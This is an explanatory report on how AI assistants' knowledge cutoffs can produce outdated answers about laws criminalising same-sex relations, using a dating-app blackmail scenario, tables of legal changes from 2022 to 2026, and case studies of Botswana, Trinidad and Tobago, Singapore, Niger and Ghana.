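# Keeping AI Knowledge of Anti-Homosexuality Laws Current and Accurate

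## The question, and how an assistant comes to know a law

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer legal questions for people who don't have access to a lawyer. Some gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people ask about laws that make their own relationships a crime. Parliaments and courts keep changing these laws, but an assistant draws much of its legal knowledge from text that its developer collected before a fixed date. It may therefore describe a law that is no longer in force as current, or miss a new one, and someone may act on that answer.

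Suppose a man meets someone on a dating app. They exchange photographs, and by evening the other person has sent him a screenshot of his pictures next to a list of his relatives and demanded money. He has not told his family that he is gay. He describes what has happened to an AI assistant and asks whether he should go to the police.

In many places the advice to victims is short. The Irish police, the Gardaí, urge them not to pay, to save evidence such as screenshots, and to report the crime to the police and the platform, according to *Sexual extortion targeting young men rising, Gardaí and Interpol warn* in Ireland's Gay Community News (GCN). The Dublin man in GCN's *Irish gay man shares experience of extortion attempt after being targeted* took screenshots and went to his local station, where officers reassured him that they had dealt with such cases before. Reporting the crime did not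 achieve much, since the blackmailer posted the pictures on the Facebook page of the man's brother the next day, and the man had heard nothing more by January 2026. But he ran no legal risk in telling the officers he was gay, because Ireland does not punish sex between men.

In a country that does, the same advice can put him in danger. He can hardly explain the threat without explaining the photographs, so his complaint may give the police evidence against him. Blackmailers count on this. In Context's *Kenya LGBTQ+ dating app blackmail cases go to court*, a 24-year-old Kenyan who goes by Joe says the men who beat and robbed him assumed that, because he is gay, he would never go to the police. When he spoke, in 2024, gay sex carried up to 14 years in prison in Kenya. Joe went to the police anyway and testified in a Nairobi court; two Kenyan rights groups were then bringing around ten such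 cases. So even under a criminal ban, silence is not always the right answer, though it is a common one. Jumbe (2025), in *Emotional Blackmail of Gender and Sexually Diverse Persons*, describes similar ambushes in Ghana and Malawi, and says victims can rarely report them to the police or even to their families.

### What the laws punish

Criminalisation means making consensual same-sex acts between adults a crime, either by statute or by a court ruling that restores such a statute. ILGA World, the worldwide federation of LGBTI organisations, counted 65 United Nations member states with such a law in its June 2026 update, *Pride Month*, about a third of the membership. Outright International's *Global Map* (2026) gives the same number.

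These laws centre on sexual acts. Some statutes name sex between men, or between women. Many older ones refer to acts "against the order of nature" or "gross indecency", and leave police and courts to decide what the words cover. The maximum penalty is death, which could apply in seven of the 64 criminalising states, according to ILGA World's 2025 figures, reported by the Australian news site OUTinPerth. Because the offence is an act and not an orientation, a dating profile and a few photographs do not prove that the man with the blackmailer committed it. An officer may still arrest him, but a defence lawyer would probably start with that lack of proof.

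Other laws apply even to people who have not had sex. "Promotion" or "propaganda" laws punish speech, and ILGA World names Kazakhstan and Belarus among the states that recently banned sharing information on "non-traditional sexual orientations". Meduza's *I felt like my life was over* (2025) describes a case in Russia where such a law was applied broadly. A transgender woman reported a robbery, and the authorities charged her with "LGBT propaganda", saying that her dating-site profile promoted gender transition. They fined her 100,000 rubles (about $1,220) and never caught the robbers. Svetlana Bronnikova, the journalist who investigated these cases, found that blackmailers in Russia now often threaten to report their victims for the same offence.

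Other laws restrict association by keeping groups that work for LGBTI rights from registering or operating. In the 2025 figures that OUTinPerth reported, 61 states limited expression about gender and sexuality, and 61 had legal barriers to association. Some countries also make it an offence to know of a same-sex offence and not report it. Such a duty would apply to a friend, doctor or landlord the man confides in. An assistant that checks only whether sex between men is legal would miss these laws.

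### Where the assistant's answer comes from

The man may have nobody else to ask. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some had used a chatbot because they had no one else to ask, and two who had not come out valued being able to confide in it privately. Others held back, including one participant who would not mention his gender or orientation because he feared that a government hunting for transgender people might find the record. LGBTQ+ participants used chatbots for such advice somewhat less than the other participants did.

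Hobbs and colleagues did not ask about crime or the police, and more than a third of their participants lived in the United States. Their survey makes it plausible that people ask the blackmail question, but it doesn't show how often. No one appears to have published a study of the whole path from an outdated law in a model, through bad advice, to harm at a police station. There is evidence for the separate steps, but it is an inference that each leads to the next.

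An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, lists among its training data publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Such a mix may include statutes, news reports, travel advice and old blog posts about a country's sodomy law. Training on these documents makes the model more likely to write some sentences about that country than others, but the model does not keep the documents as files it can open and check.

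A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page gives 16 February 2026 for that model; Anthropic gives May 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. If a parliament repealed its ban in April 2026, the repeal would fall after OpenAI's date and before both of Anthropic's, so two assistants could give opposite answers to the same question. The stated date is also only approximate. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and Weller, 2024) found that a model's knowledge of a given source often stops at a quite different point from the stated cutoff.

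New models come out quickly, but older ones stay in service beside them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the launch date of Claude Fable 5.2 as 9 November 2026, ten weeks after version 5.1. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed seven models, with cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026. How up to date an answer about the law is depends partly on which model the man is using, and he may well not know which one it is.

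A user cannot tell from an assistant's answer how old the information behind it is. Statute books carry a year and news articles usually carry a date, but a model's weights do not attach dates to claims. Stale knowledge, a belief that was true until the law changed, therefore reads exactly like current knowledge. The model will write that same-sex relations are legal somewhere in the same present tense whether the text behind the claim dates from 2012 or from last spring.

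Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give an example from workplace safety in *LLMLagBench*. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model answered from older, less protective American standards. It did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, or that its information might be out of date. This is one anecdote, and a slightly muddled one, because American and European rules differ anyway. Still, the man with the blackmailer could also get a rule that is old, from the wrong country, or both.

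Many assistants can also search the web. The software sends a query to a search engine and gives the model the resulting pages along with the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. This is called retrieval, and it can bring in a law that changed yesterday, but only if a search takes place and finds the right pages. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model with access to search may fail to detect that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results. The man's question looks easy to miss because he asked only whether to go to the police and did not mention the law or whether it had changed.

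Developers can also supply recent facts through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company's software gives the model at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* page describes it as a source of up-to-date information. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025, because the model would deny it based on its training data alone. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose cutoff was a year after the inauguration. In a notice about other events after the cutoff, Anthropic wrote that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

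A system prompt can also instruct the model to admit the limits of its knowledge. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to give its latest information on current events, add that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. On legal questions, the model should provide the facts a person needs to decide, rather than a confident recommendation, and note that it is not a lawyer. If the model follows these instructions, the man gets an answer with a warning. But the instructions do not prove that it will follow them. Anthropic also publishes only a version that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and its updates to these prompts do not apply to products that other companies build on Claude.

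### The law, the police and the man himself

The man asked one question, but a useful answer has to cover what the law is today, what the police do, and what he should do.

The law in a given place on a given day is definite, even if it takes some work to find out. An assistant that gets it wrong can harm a man who asks for help because he is being blackmailed over same-sex relations. If it gives him false reassurance that such relations are legal, or that reporting is safe, he may walk into a police station and incriminate himself. A false warning that they are a crime, or that reporting is dangerous, may lead him to go on paying a blackmailer whom the police would have pursued. There is no cautious default, because an assistant that always warned would fail a man in Dublin, where same-sex relations are legal and he could report the blackmail.

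An assistant could state the law correctly and still mislead the man about how the police will treat him, because the penal code doesn't determine how officers behave. England has no law against sex between men, yet in the BBC's *Police accused of ‘homophobic assumptions’ over victims of blackmail on Grindr*, a police watchdog told the Hertfordshire force to examine whether such assumptions had contributed to failures in its investigation. The BBC had learned of five suspected cases in one area, at least four of them connected to the same gang. In India, where same-sex relations are also legal, police who had arrested three men for blackmail promised other victims complete confidentiality but still believed that many were staying away for fear of the social consequences, according to The Free Press Journal's *Hyderabad*. Kenya, by contrast, bans same-sex relations and, by Context's account,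 has hostile police, but victims there have testified in court.

What he should do depends on both of these and on much that he has not typed, including what the photographs show, how his family would react, and whether he can reach a lawyer or a local group that knows which officers to approach. He may fear exposure more than prison. Erasing 76 Crimes (2025) reported that one Ugandan's blackmailer threatened to expose him to his village's leaders.

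He may also live under more than one country's law. In the Australian state of Victoria, attackers have used dating apps to lure gay and bisexual men, film the assault and demand money, according to LiFO's *Gay διεθνείς φοιτητές στην Αυστραλία εκβιάζονται με απειλές outing μέσω dating apps*, a Greek magazine report that draws on Guardian Australia. Twelve men at a community forum said they had been attacked this way, and only two had told the police. Some of the victims are students from countries that criminalise homosexuality, and blackmailers threaten to send the footage to relatives back home. Victoria's law gives such a student no reason to fear the police there, but when his visa runs out, his home country's law will apply to him again.

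## How often these laws change, and in which direction

These laws changed in both directions in 2025. Burkina Faso, which had never made sex between men a crime, had done so by the end of September. Judges in Saint Lucia struck down a ban the same year.

For two decades most changes decriminalized gay sex, as Saint Lucia's did. The number of countries with laws against it fell from more than 90 at the beginning of the 2000s to a low of 63, according to *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations* (Stewart, 2026). According to Salerno's *LGBTQ rights update*, a yearly tally for the news site Erasing 76 Crimes, no state made sodomy a crime between 2019 and 2024. Then Iraq and Mali did so in the same year, and other states followed.

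Most entries in the table below come from two news articles. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Après le Sénégal, le Niger criminalise l'homosexualité* (2026) supplies dates for West Africa. PinkNews' *One-third of the world still criminalises consensual same-sex acts*, which reports on ILGA World's 2024 survey, covers Iraq and Uganda. ETV Bharat's *Top UK Appeals Court Rules Gay Sex Not A Crime* (2026) covers the long court case in Trinidad and Tobago, which went up to the Privy Council in London. The table lists changes from January 2022 to mid-November 2026 that altered whether sex between consenting adults is a crime across a whole country, or that raised the penalty.

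| Kind | Date | Country | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended | 2022 | Antigua and Barbuda | Judges struck down the ban | Stewart |
| Ended | August 2022 | Saint Kitts and Nevis | A court struck down the ban | Stewart |
| Ended | November 2022 | Singapore | Parliament voted for repeal | Stewart |
| Ended | December 2022 | Barbados | The High Court struck down the ban | Stewart |
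| Ended | 2023 | Mauritius | Ban ended | Stewart |
| Ended | 2023 | Cook Islands (not a UN member) | Ban ended | Stewart |
| Ended | April 2024 | Dominica | Judges struck down the ban | Stewart |
| Ended | 2024 | Namibia | Ban ended | Stewart |
| Ended | 2024 | Niue (not a UN member) | Ban ended; the news came out in 2025 | Salerno |
| Ended | 2025 | Saint Lucia | Judges struck down the ban | Stewart |
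| Ended | November 2026 | Trinidad and Tobago | The Privy Council struck down the ban | ETV Bharat |
| Newly created | 2024 | Iraq | A statute codified a ban that already existed in practice | PinkNews |
| Newly created | December 2024 | Mali | First ban | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Newly created | September 2025 | Burkina Faso | First ban | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Newly created | 2026 (month disputed) | Niger | First ban | Stewart |
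| Reinstated | March 2025 | Trinidad and Tobago | The Court of Appeal restored the ban | ETV Bharat |
| Made harsher | 2023 | Uganda | Death penalty possible in some cases | PinkNews |
| Made harsher | March 2026 | Senegal | Prison term up from 1–5 years to 5–10 | La Nouvelle Tribune |

Saint Lucia's ruling dates from the second half of 2025, because ILGA World lists it among events after June of that year. The ruling did not come from the Privy Council, which first ruled on the constitutionality of such laws in November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Trinidad and Tobago* (2026). The Dominican Republic also ended a ban in 2025, but it has no row in the table because the change applied only to its armed forces. Botswana has no row either, because the provisions it recently deleted had been struck down by its courts more than six years earlier.

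### Checking the list against ILGA World's totals

ILGA World's yearly totals should show whether the list is complete. It counted 62 criminalising UN members in 2024 (60 by law and two in practice), 64 in 2025 and 65 in May 2026. The 2024 figure already excluded Dominica and presumably included Iraq as one of the two that banned same-sex relations in practice. Subtracting Namibia and Saint Lucia from the 2024 figure and adding Mali, Trinidad and Tobago and Burkina Faso gives 63 for May 2026, two fewer than ILGA World counted.

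Part of the problem is that ILGA World's 2025 and 2026 updates both list Trinidad and Tobago's reinstated ban among the year's developments. If ILGA World added it to the total only in 2026, the rise from 64 to 65 makes sense, since two new bans minus Saint Lucia adds one. But the earlier rise from 62 to 64 is then unexplained, because Mali and Namibia cancel out and the total should have stayed at 62. ILGA World also wrote in 2026 that the number had just risen for the first time in almost a decade, which is hard to reconcile with a rise the year before. It may have reclassified two states between counts, which would change the total without any law changing. Neither update mentions a reclassification, and the totals still can't be reconciled with the events.

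The May 2026 count does not include Niger. *Niger criminalises same sex intimacy for the first time in its history* (Human Dignity Trust) included it and counted 66 countries in June. After the Privy Council's decision, *Ruling against Trinidad's anti-gay laws sets precedent for others* (Salerno, 2026) lowered the Erasing 76 Crimes figure back to 65.

That site had also counted 65 at the start of the year, but its list then included Trinidad and Tobago and not Niger. An assistant that had learned the correct number of criminalising countries could still name the wrong ones. Salerno counted two countries joining the criminalising group and two leaving it in both 2024 and 2025, so he found no net change in either year. He included Niue's decriminalisation in 2025, when it was reported, although it happened in 2024. Counting it in 2024 would produce a net fall of one that year and a net rise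 of one in 2025.

### The rate of change

The table lists sixteen changes of status in just under five years, or a little over three a year. Eleven ended a ban, four created a ban, and one restored a previous ban. Uganda and Senegal changed their penalties but not their status.

Fourteen of the sixteen changes took place in UN member states, or about 2.9 a year. That is 1.5 per cent of the 193 members each year, or 4.4 per cent of the roughly 65 that criminalise. The second figure includes new bans, though, and a country creating its first ban was not among the 65 beforehand. Nine members ended a ban, so a ban had about a 3 per cent chance of ending in any given year. Five created or restored one, which is less than 1 per cent a year of the countries without a ban.

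Over the whole period, 180 of the 193 members never changed status, and a model several years out of date would still be right about Ireland and Kenya.

But the changes cluster by region. *HIV workers warn LGBTQ+ people are facing ‘witch-hunt’ after Niger anti-gay law* (Sugg, 2026) lists five criminalising countries in the Americas in June 2026. Without Trinidad and Tobago there are now four: Grenada, Guyana, Jamaica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Nine countries had bans at the beginning of 2022, and five of them have since ended theirs, while Trinidad and Tobago went from legal to illegal and back. That is seven changes among ten countries, or about 14 per cent a year, nearly ten times the world rate. The rate was higher still, over a shorter time, in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where all three members of the Alliance of Sahel States (Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger)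 created bans within about a year and a half.

The people who most need the answer probably live in these places or come from them. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have counted where such questions come from. But a man in Niamey, Niger's capital, has far more reason than a man in Dublin to ask an assistant whether his relationship is legal, and an old answer about Niger is wrong.

It is easier to guess where the next change will come than when. For 2026, Salerno expected Niger to criminalise homosexuality, and it did. He thought Guyana and Grenada were the most likely to decriminalise it, but neither had by mid-November. He did not expect the Privy Council to rule until 2027 or later, but it ruled in November, at least seven weeks earlier. His list of candidates has not shrunk. The ruling sets a precedent for Grenada, Jamaica and Saint Vincent, which also have the Privy Council as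 their final court. In Ghana, Parliament passed a new bill and then decided to reconsider it to correct mistakes, according to Pulse Ghana's *Bagbin assures parliament will correct errors and pass anti-LGBTQ+ bill*. In Gabon, a deputy has proposed a ban on homosexuality, with support from others in the chamber, according to Gabon Media Time's *Assemblée nationale : le débat sur la pénalisation de l’homosexualité relancé*.

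### Three new bans in the Sahel

Mali's law dates from December 2024. Manoël-Florisse (2026), in *Mali*, reports what he describes as the first convictions in late October 2026, when two men each received a year in prison for "unnatural" acts. Earlier that month, two men suspected of being gay were murdered in the capital, Bamako. Anyone looking for convictions during the law's first 22 months would have found none, and might have assumed it was not being enforced.

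Even the year a law changed is easy to get wrong. On 12 June 2026, Stewart wrote in *Niger adopts anti-LGBTQ law, threatens up to 20 years in prison* (2026) that Mali and Burkina Faso had both criminalised homosexuality in 2024. Two days later, on the same website, he gave 2025 for both. La Nouvelle Tribune gives December 2024 for Mali and September 2025 for Burkina Faso, which fits Salerno's tallies and ILGA World's updates. Each of Stewart's articles is right about one country and wrong about the other, so a model trained on both would have conflicting dates for each country.

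Burkina Faso adopted its law in September 2025. The law carries up to five years in prison for same-sex acts, according to Africanews' *Afrique de l’Ouest : inquiétudes sur les droits humains face aux lois anti-LGBT+* (2026). Salerno adds that the country made same-sex marriage a crime in 2025 and passed a ban on LGBTQ expression. None of these accounts gives the day the law took effect, which an assistant would need to answer someone asking about an event that autumn.

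Niger went further. Article 282 of its old penal code punished same-sex acts only where one person was under 21. Radio France Internationale summarised the new code's five articles on the subject in allAfrica's *Niger*. Same-sex relations, an "indecent" or "unnatural" act, and changing or trying to change one's sex all carry five to ten years in prison, with fines of up to 100 million CFA francs (about €150,000). A same-sex wedding carries ten to twenty years for the couple, the witnesses and the organisers, and running or taking part in a gay club or association carries the same term. Fines can reach 500 million francs, and judges may not suspend a sentence or allow for mitigating circumstances.

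Niger's new penal code is also loosely worded. *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the clause on weddings, which covers people who merely consented to the celebration. Stewart points out that the main offence covers "intersex" and "asexual" acts, with no apparent definition of either. Dalal (2026) argues in *Niger’s New Anti-LGBTQIA+ Law Violates the Human Rights of Intersex Persons* that Article 390 criminalizes people born with bodies that are not typically male or female.

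For the man being blackmailed, the clause on associations may matter as much as the one on sex. If going to the police seems too risky, an assistant will naturally suggest a local LGBT group. In Niger, the minimum sentence for taking part in such a group is as long as the maximum sentence for the sexual act.

Sources disagree about when the code took effect. Nigerdiaspora's *Nouveau Code pénal du Niger* describes it as an ordinance dated 16 February 2026 and printed in the official journal on 27 March. Human Dignity Trust also believes that the change dates from February and that news outlets missed it. But La Nouvelle Tribune writes that the government promulgated the code on 11 June, and an adviser to the justice minister told the Associated Press that it took effect that day. The February and March dates are better evidence of when the government made the law, because they come with an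 ordinance number and a journal issue. They don't settle when it became binding, since a law can take effect some time after publication. Agence France-Presse certainly read the journal on 11 June, and the story spread that day.

The code's length, 129 pages, helps explain how a ban this severe went unnoticed for weeks. Nigerdiaspora's own article about the code, written the day after the news broke, covers corruption, terrorism and money laundering but does not mention same-sex relations. An assistant that searched the web for Niger's new penal code and retrieved only that article would not have learned of the ban.

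The delay also matters for models with recent cutoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff is the day of the ordinance, and Claude Opus 5's falls between the journal's issue and the first news reports. Neither model could have information about the ban unless its training data included the official journal or something that drew on it. Claude Opus 5 may therefore lack that information even though its stated cutoff is later than the ban.

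### A model that stops at the start of 2025

Take an assistant whose knowledge ends on 1 January 2025, and suppose someone uses it in December 2026 with web search turned off.

The model's answers would falsely reassure users that same-sex relations are legal in Burkina Faso and Niger, and falsely warn them that they are a crime in Saint Lucia. For Senegal, the answers would correctly state that same-sex relations are a crime but give the penalty as one to five years instead of the current five to ten. They would probably also give a false warning about Niue, where the ban ended before the model's cutoff but the news came out after it.

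Mali is harder to predict because its ban dates from December 2024. The model's training data might include a few weeks of reports about the law, alongside many years of text describing Mali as a country without a ban. We can only guess whether those few reports would be enough for the model to answer correctly.

The model would be right about Trinidad and Tobago, but only because the law changed back to match what it had learned. It had learned that the High Court struck down the ban in 2018, which became false reassurance in March 2025. Metro Weekly's *British Court Overturns Trinidad and Tobago's Gay Sex Ban* (2026) notes that from then men once more faced up to five years in prison for "buggery", the old statutory term for anal sex. The British court's ruling on 10 November 2026 made the model's answer correct again without anyone updating the model.

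If the developer had tested this model in December on whether same-sex relations are legal in each of the 193 UN members, it would have scored 190, or 98.4 per cent, provided it got Mali right. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but a man in Niamey or Ouagadougou who relied on the model would wrongly believe he had nothing to fear from the law.

### False warnings and false reassurance

Stale knowledge mostly produced false warnings until 2024, and may have produced false reassurance more often since 2025. The pattern through 2024 is well supported. Of the eleven changes of status from 2022 to 2024, nine ended a ban, and a model that missed them would have kept warning people about laws that no longer existed. Of the other two, only Mali is a clear case of false reassurance, because an assistant unaware of Iraq's new statute could still have known that the authorities there punished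 gay men.

The second half of the claim has much weaker support. Since the start of 2025, three changes have created or restored a ban and two have ended one. Trinidad and Tobago is counted in both groups, and one more court ruling against a ban would make the totals equal.

A count of changes is also incomplete because an assistant's errors depend on everything that has happened since its knowledge cutoff. The next table shows what a model would get wrong in December 2026 for different cutoffs. It assumes that the model knows every change reported before its cutoff and none reported later, although no real model has such a clean cutoff. The table leaves out Iraq.

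| Knowledge stops on | False warnings | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2022 | 10: Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Singapore, Barbados, Mauritius, Cook Islands, Dominica, Namibia, Niue, Saint Lucia | 3: Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger |
| 1 January 2023 | 6: Mauritius, Cook Islands, Dominica, Namibia, Niue, Saint Lucia | 3: Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger |
| 1 January 2024 | 4: Dominica, Namibia, Niue, Saint Lucia | 3: Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger |
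| 1 January 2025 | 2: Niue, Saint Lucia | 2: Burkina Faso, Niger |
| 1 January 2026 | 1: Trinidad and Tobago | 1: Niger |
| 1 July 2026 | 1: Trinidad and Tobago | None |

On this count, false reassurance is now no more common than false warning, even for models with recent cutoffs, though it briefly was. In July 2026, a model with a cutoff at the start of 2025 would have wrongly reassured people in three countries, including Trinidad and Tobago, and wrongly warned people in two. The Privy Council's ruling then removed Trinidad and Tobago from the first group, leaving two countries in each.

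Counting countries also gives Niue the same weight as Niger. Salerno observes that the states that criminalised in 2024 and 2025 have large populations, though Trinidad and Tobago is an exception, while three of the four that ended their bans are microstates. The claim about false reassurance looks much stronger when measured by the number of people who might receive a wrong answer than by the number of countries.

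An outdated model no longer errs mainly on the side of caution. In 2023 a developer could reasonably have assumed that old knowledge of these laws would, at worst, frighten someone unnecessarily. New laws in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have made that assumption wrong. Penalties have only risen, with increases in Uganda and Senegal, and a model that missed either change would understate the danger.

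## When a law counts as in force

A law is in force on a given day if it legally binds people on that day. By then it has received any signature it needs, the government has published it, its start date has arrived, and no court or government has suspended it or struck it down. An assistant that knows about every recent event can still get the law wrong if it mistakes a vote in parliament for a law or a first ruling for a final one.

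Ghana's constitution sets out most of these steps in a single clause of Article 106. A bill becomes law only once Parliament has passed it and the president has assented by signing it. It cannot come into force until the Gazette, the official journal, has published it, and Parliament may postpone it further. Other countries use other procedures, as Niger's military government did with its ordinance.

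The table follows a new ban from proposal to removal and gives what an assistant can properly claim at each stage.

| Stage | What has happened | An assistant may say | It may not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Someone has proposed a text | That the proposal exists, and which law applies meanwhile | That the conduct is now a crime |
| Passage | Parliament has voted for the text | That Parliament has passed a bill, with the date | That the country has outlawed the conduct |
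| Assent | The head of state has signed | That the bill has become law | That it applies today, unless the start date is known |
| Publication | The official journal has printed the law | What the offences and penalties are | That the law took effect the same day |
| Start date | The day fixed for the law to begin has come | That the law is in force | That it covers what people did earlier |
| Challenge | Someone has asked a court to strike the law down | That the law still applies, unless a court has suspended it | That people can ignore it |
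| Ruling | A court has upheld the law, or struck down all or part of it | Which court ruled, and on which sections | That the matter is closed, if an appeal is possible |
| Appeal | A higher court has taken the case | What applies until it rules, and which court has the last word | How it will rule |
| Removal of the text | The government has deleted the dead words from the code | That the code now matches the ruling | That the conduct was a crime until that day |

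A repeal passes through the same early stages as a ban. An assistant that reports a ban too soon gives a false warning, but if it reports a repeal too soon, it falsely reassures people, because the old offence still applies until the repeal takes effect.

The start date also matters for past acts, because criminal laws do not normally apply to anything done before they took effect, a rule set out in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. If the photographs on the blackmailer's phone date from 2023 and the country's first ban took effect in 2025, they are not evidence of a crime under that ban, though a police officer may not check the dates. A report that a law was "struck down" needs the same care, because a court can remove some sections and leave the others in force, as Uganda's Constitutional Court did with the 2023 Anti-Homosexuality Act.

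### Botswana and Trinidad and Tobago: struck down, then appealed

Section 164 of Botswana's penal code punished "carnal knowledge" against "the order of nature" with up to seven years in prison, according to MambaOnline's *Historic Step*. In June 2019 the High Court declared sections 164 and 165 unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous (Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, 2019). The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2021.

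The words stayed in the code for more than four years after that. On 26 March 2026 the government published a notice deleting them. Mmegi's *Botswana finally buries Colonial-Era anti-gay laws* identifies the notice as the Rectification of the Laws (Penal Code) Order and says it removed paragraphs (a) and (c) of section 164, leaving only the ban on bestiality. Parliament did not have to vote on the change. According to Legalbrief's *Same-sex ban officially removed* (2026), Attorney-General Dick Bayford made it in his role as Law Revision Commissioner, and it brought the written law into line with the two rulings.

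So someone who looked up section 164 in 2024 would have found a seven-year sentence for an offence that no longer existed. Lawyers know to check a section against later judgments. A language model trained on many copies of the code and only a few of the judgment may not connect the two, and an assistant that retrieves the code from a government website can cite an official source for a false warning.

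News of the deletion can also mislead. PinkNews' *Botswana anti-sodomy law officially repealed after it was ruled unconstitutional* (2026) mentions both the ruling and the repeal in its headline, but UNAIDS (2026), the United Nations agency on HIV, congratulated Botswana in a press release on "fully repealing" its law. An assistant could easily conclude from that phrase that Botswana decriminalised same-sex relations in 2026, and tell someone that a relationship in 2023 had been illegal.

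It is less clear whether the ban ended in 2019 or 2021. Legalbrief credits the High Court with decriminalisation, while PinkNews says the law became unenforceable when the appeal failed. Both positions can be defended, because countries differ on whether a ruling takes effect during an appeal, and a court can suspend its own order. The difference doesn't matter for a question about the law today, but an assistant asked about the summer of 2020 should say that the High Court had struck the ban down and that the government was appealing.

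Trinidad and Tobago was at the same stage that summer. Its High Court had ruled in April 2018, in a case brought by the activist Jason Jones, that the bans on "buggery" and "serious indecency" violated the constitution, and the state had appealed. In 2020, both countries' governments were trying to overturn High Court victories for gay men. Botswana's Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal, but Trinidad and Tobago's allowed the state's appeal in March 2025, by two votes to one.

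The judges there disagreed about a savings clause, a provision that shields laws older than the constitution from challenges based on the rights it lists. Parliament had rewritten the colonial offence in the Sexual Offences Act of 1986 and raised the maximum penalty for buggery to 25 years. The High Court held that the clause did not protect the rewritten offence. The majority in the Court of Appeal held that this was still the old offence with a new number, and restored it with the old maximum of five years. The maximum for serious indecency became two years.

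After March 2025, an assistant could therefore have known that the ban was back and still misstated the penalty. If it had looked up the Act, it would have told a man in Port of Spain that the penalty was five times what it actually was.

Jones appealed to the Privy Council, which ruled against the ban in November 2026. That ruling is final, though Parliament could still pass a new law or change the constitution. The printed Act may continue to list the offences for a long time, as Botswana's code did.

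A High Court ruling under appeal is good law while it stands, and the assistant should not tell people to disregard it. The assistant should add that the ruling may be overturned. That possibility matters more to a man deciding whether to sign a witness statement for a trial two years away than to one deciding whether to call the police this evening.

### Singapore: a ban that the government did not enforce

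Section 377A of Singapore's Penal Code punished "gross indecency" between men, in public or in private, with up to two years in prison. Parliament kept the section when it reviewed the code in 2007, but the government said it would not actively enforce the law. For the next fifteen years, it was broadly true both that sex between men was illegal in Singapore and that nobody prosecuted men for it, at least for consenting adults in private.

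A promise not to prosecute is weaker than a repeal because a new minister or prosecutor can withdraw it without going back to Parliament. It also leaves the police able to question people about the offence. A blackmailed man who heard only that the law was no longer enforced would be correctly informed about the courts, but he might not expect the police to question him.

In February 2022, in *Tan Seng Kee v Attorney-General*, the Court of Appeal declined to strike down section 377A but held that the whole section was unenforceable unless the Attorney-General first gave clear notice that he intended to prosecute again. The definition of "in force" does not fit this ruling well. No one had repealed the section or found it unconstitutional, but prosecutors could not use it without a public change of policy. An assistant asked about the section that spring would have had to describe the ruling,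 because neither "legal" nor "illegal" was accurate.

Parliament voted for repeal on 29 November 2022. The president assented on 27 December, and the repeal took effect on 3 January 2023, when the government published it. The section remained in the Penal Code for those five weeks. The delay probably harmed no one, given the ruling in February, but in a country that did prosecute people, someone could be arrested in that time.

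On the day Singapore's Parliament voted to repeal section 377A, it also amended the constitution. The new Article 156 allows the legislature to define marriage and prevents courts from using the constitution's fundamental liberties to strike down a law because it defines marriage as the union of a man and a woman. This protects Singapore's marriage law from the kind of lawsuit that had threatened section 377A. An assistant would be wrong to infer from the repeal that same-sex couples have the rights of married couples, such as the right to make decisions for each other in hospital.

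### Ghana: an old ban and a new bill

Ghana already punishes sex between men. Its members of parliament have also spent years on a bill that would punish much more. Confusing the existing law with the bill leads to overstating or understating what is currently illegal.

The older law is section 104(1)(b) of the Criminal Offences Act of 1960, which makes "unnatural carnal knowledge" of a consenting person aged 16 or over a misdemeanour. Graphic Online reports that the offence carries up to three years in prison. The Supreme Court of Ghana's *Dr Prince Obirikorang vrs Attorney General* (2024) reproduces the section's text, which defines the phrase as sexual intercourse "in an unnatural manner" and does not mention the sex of the people involved.

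Prince Obiri-Korang, a law lecturer, had asked the court in 2021 to strike the section down. On 24 July 2024 seven judges unanimously refused. They held that the right to privacy can give way to the prevention of crime, according to Human Dignity Trust's *Dr. Prince Obiri Korang v Attorney General*. Human Rights Watch's *Ghana Supreme Court Upholds Colonial-Era Anti-LGBT Law* (2024) reports that they also took "unnatural manner" to include the use of sex toys. That reading might extend the offence to some sex between women, though this is an inference and the court is not reported to have held it. Someone who reads only the statute may therefore think Ghana's law is narrower than it is, whereas in Botswana they would have thought the law harsher than it was.

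The new bill is the Human Sexual Rights and Family Values Bill. Parliament passed a first version in February 2024, but then-President Nana Akufo-Addo did not sign it. Two people asked the Supreme Court to block it. The court dismissed both cases in December 2024, ruling that a bill without assent was not yet a law it could review. The bill then lapsed, and Parliament passed a new version on 29 May 2026.

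Hessoun (2026) reported that vote the next day in *Le Ghana adopte une loi anti-LGBT+*. The headline means "Ghana adopts an anti-LGBT+ law", but the article explains that President John Mahama must sign the text before it enters into force. Such headlines are normal, and they don't mislead readers who go on to the first paragraph. But a search tool that passes only headlines and short extracts to the model could leave out the signature requirement.

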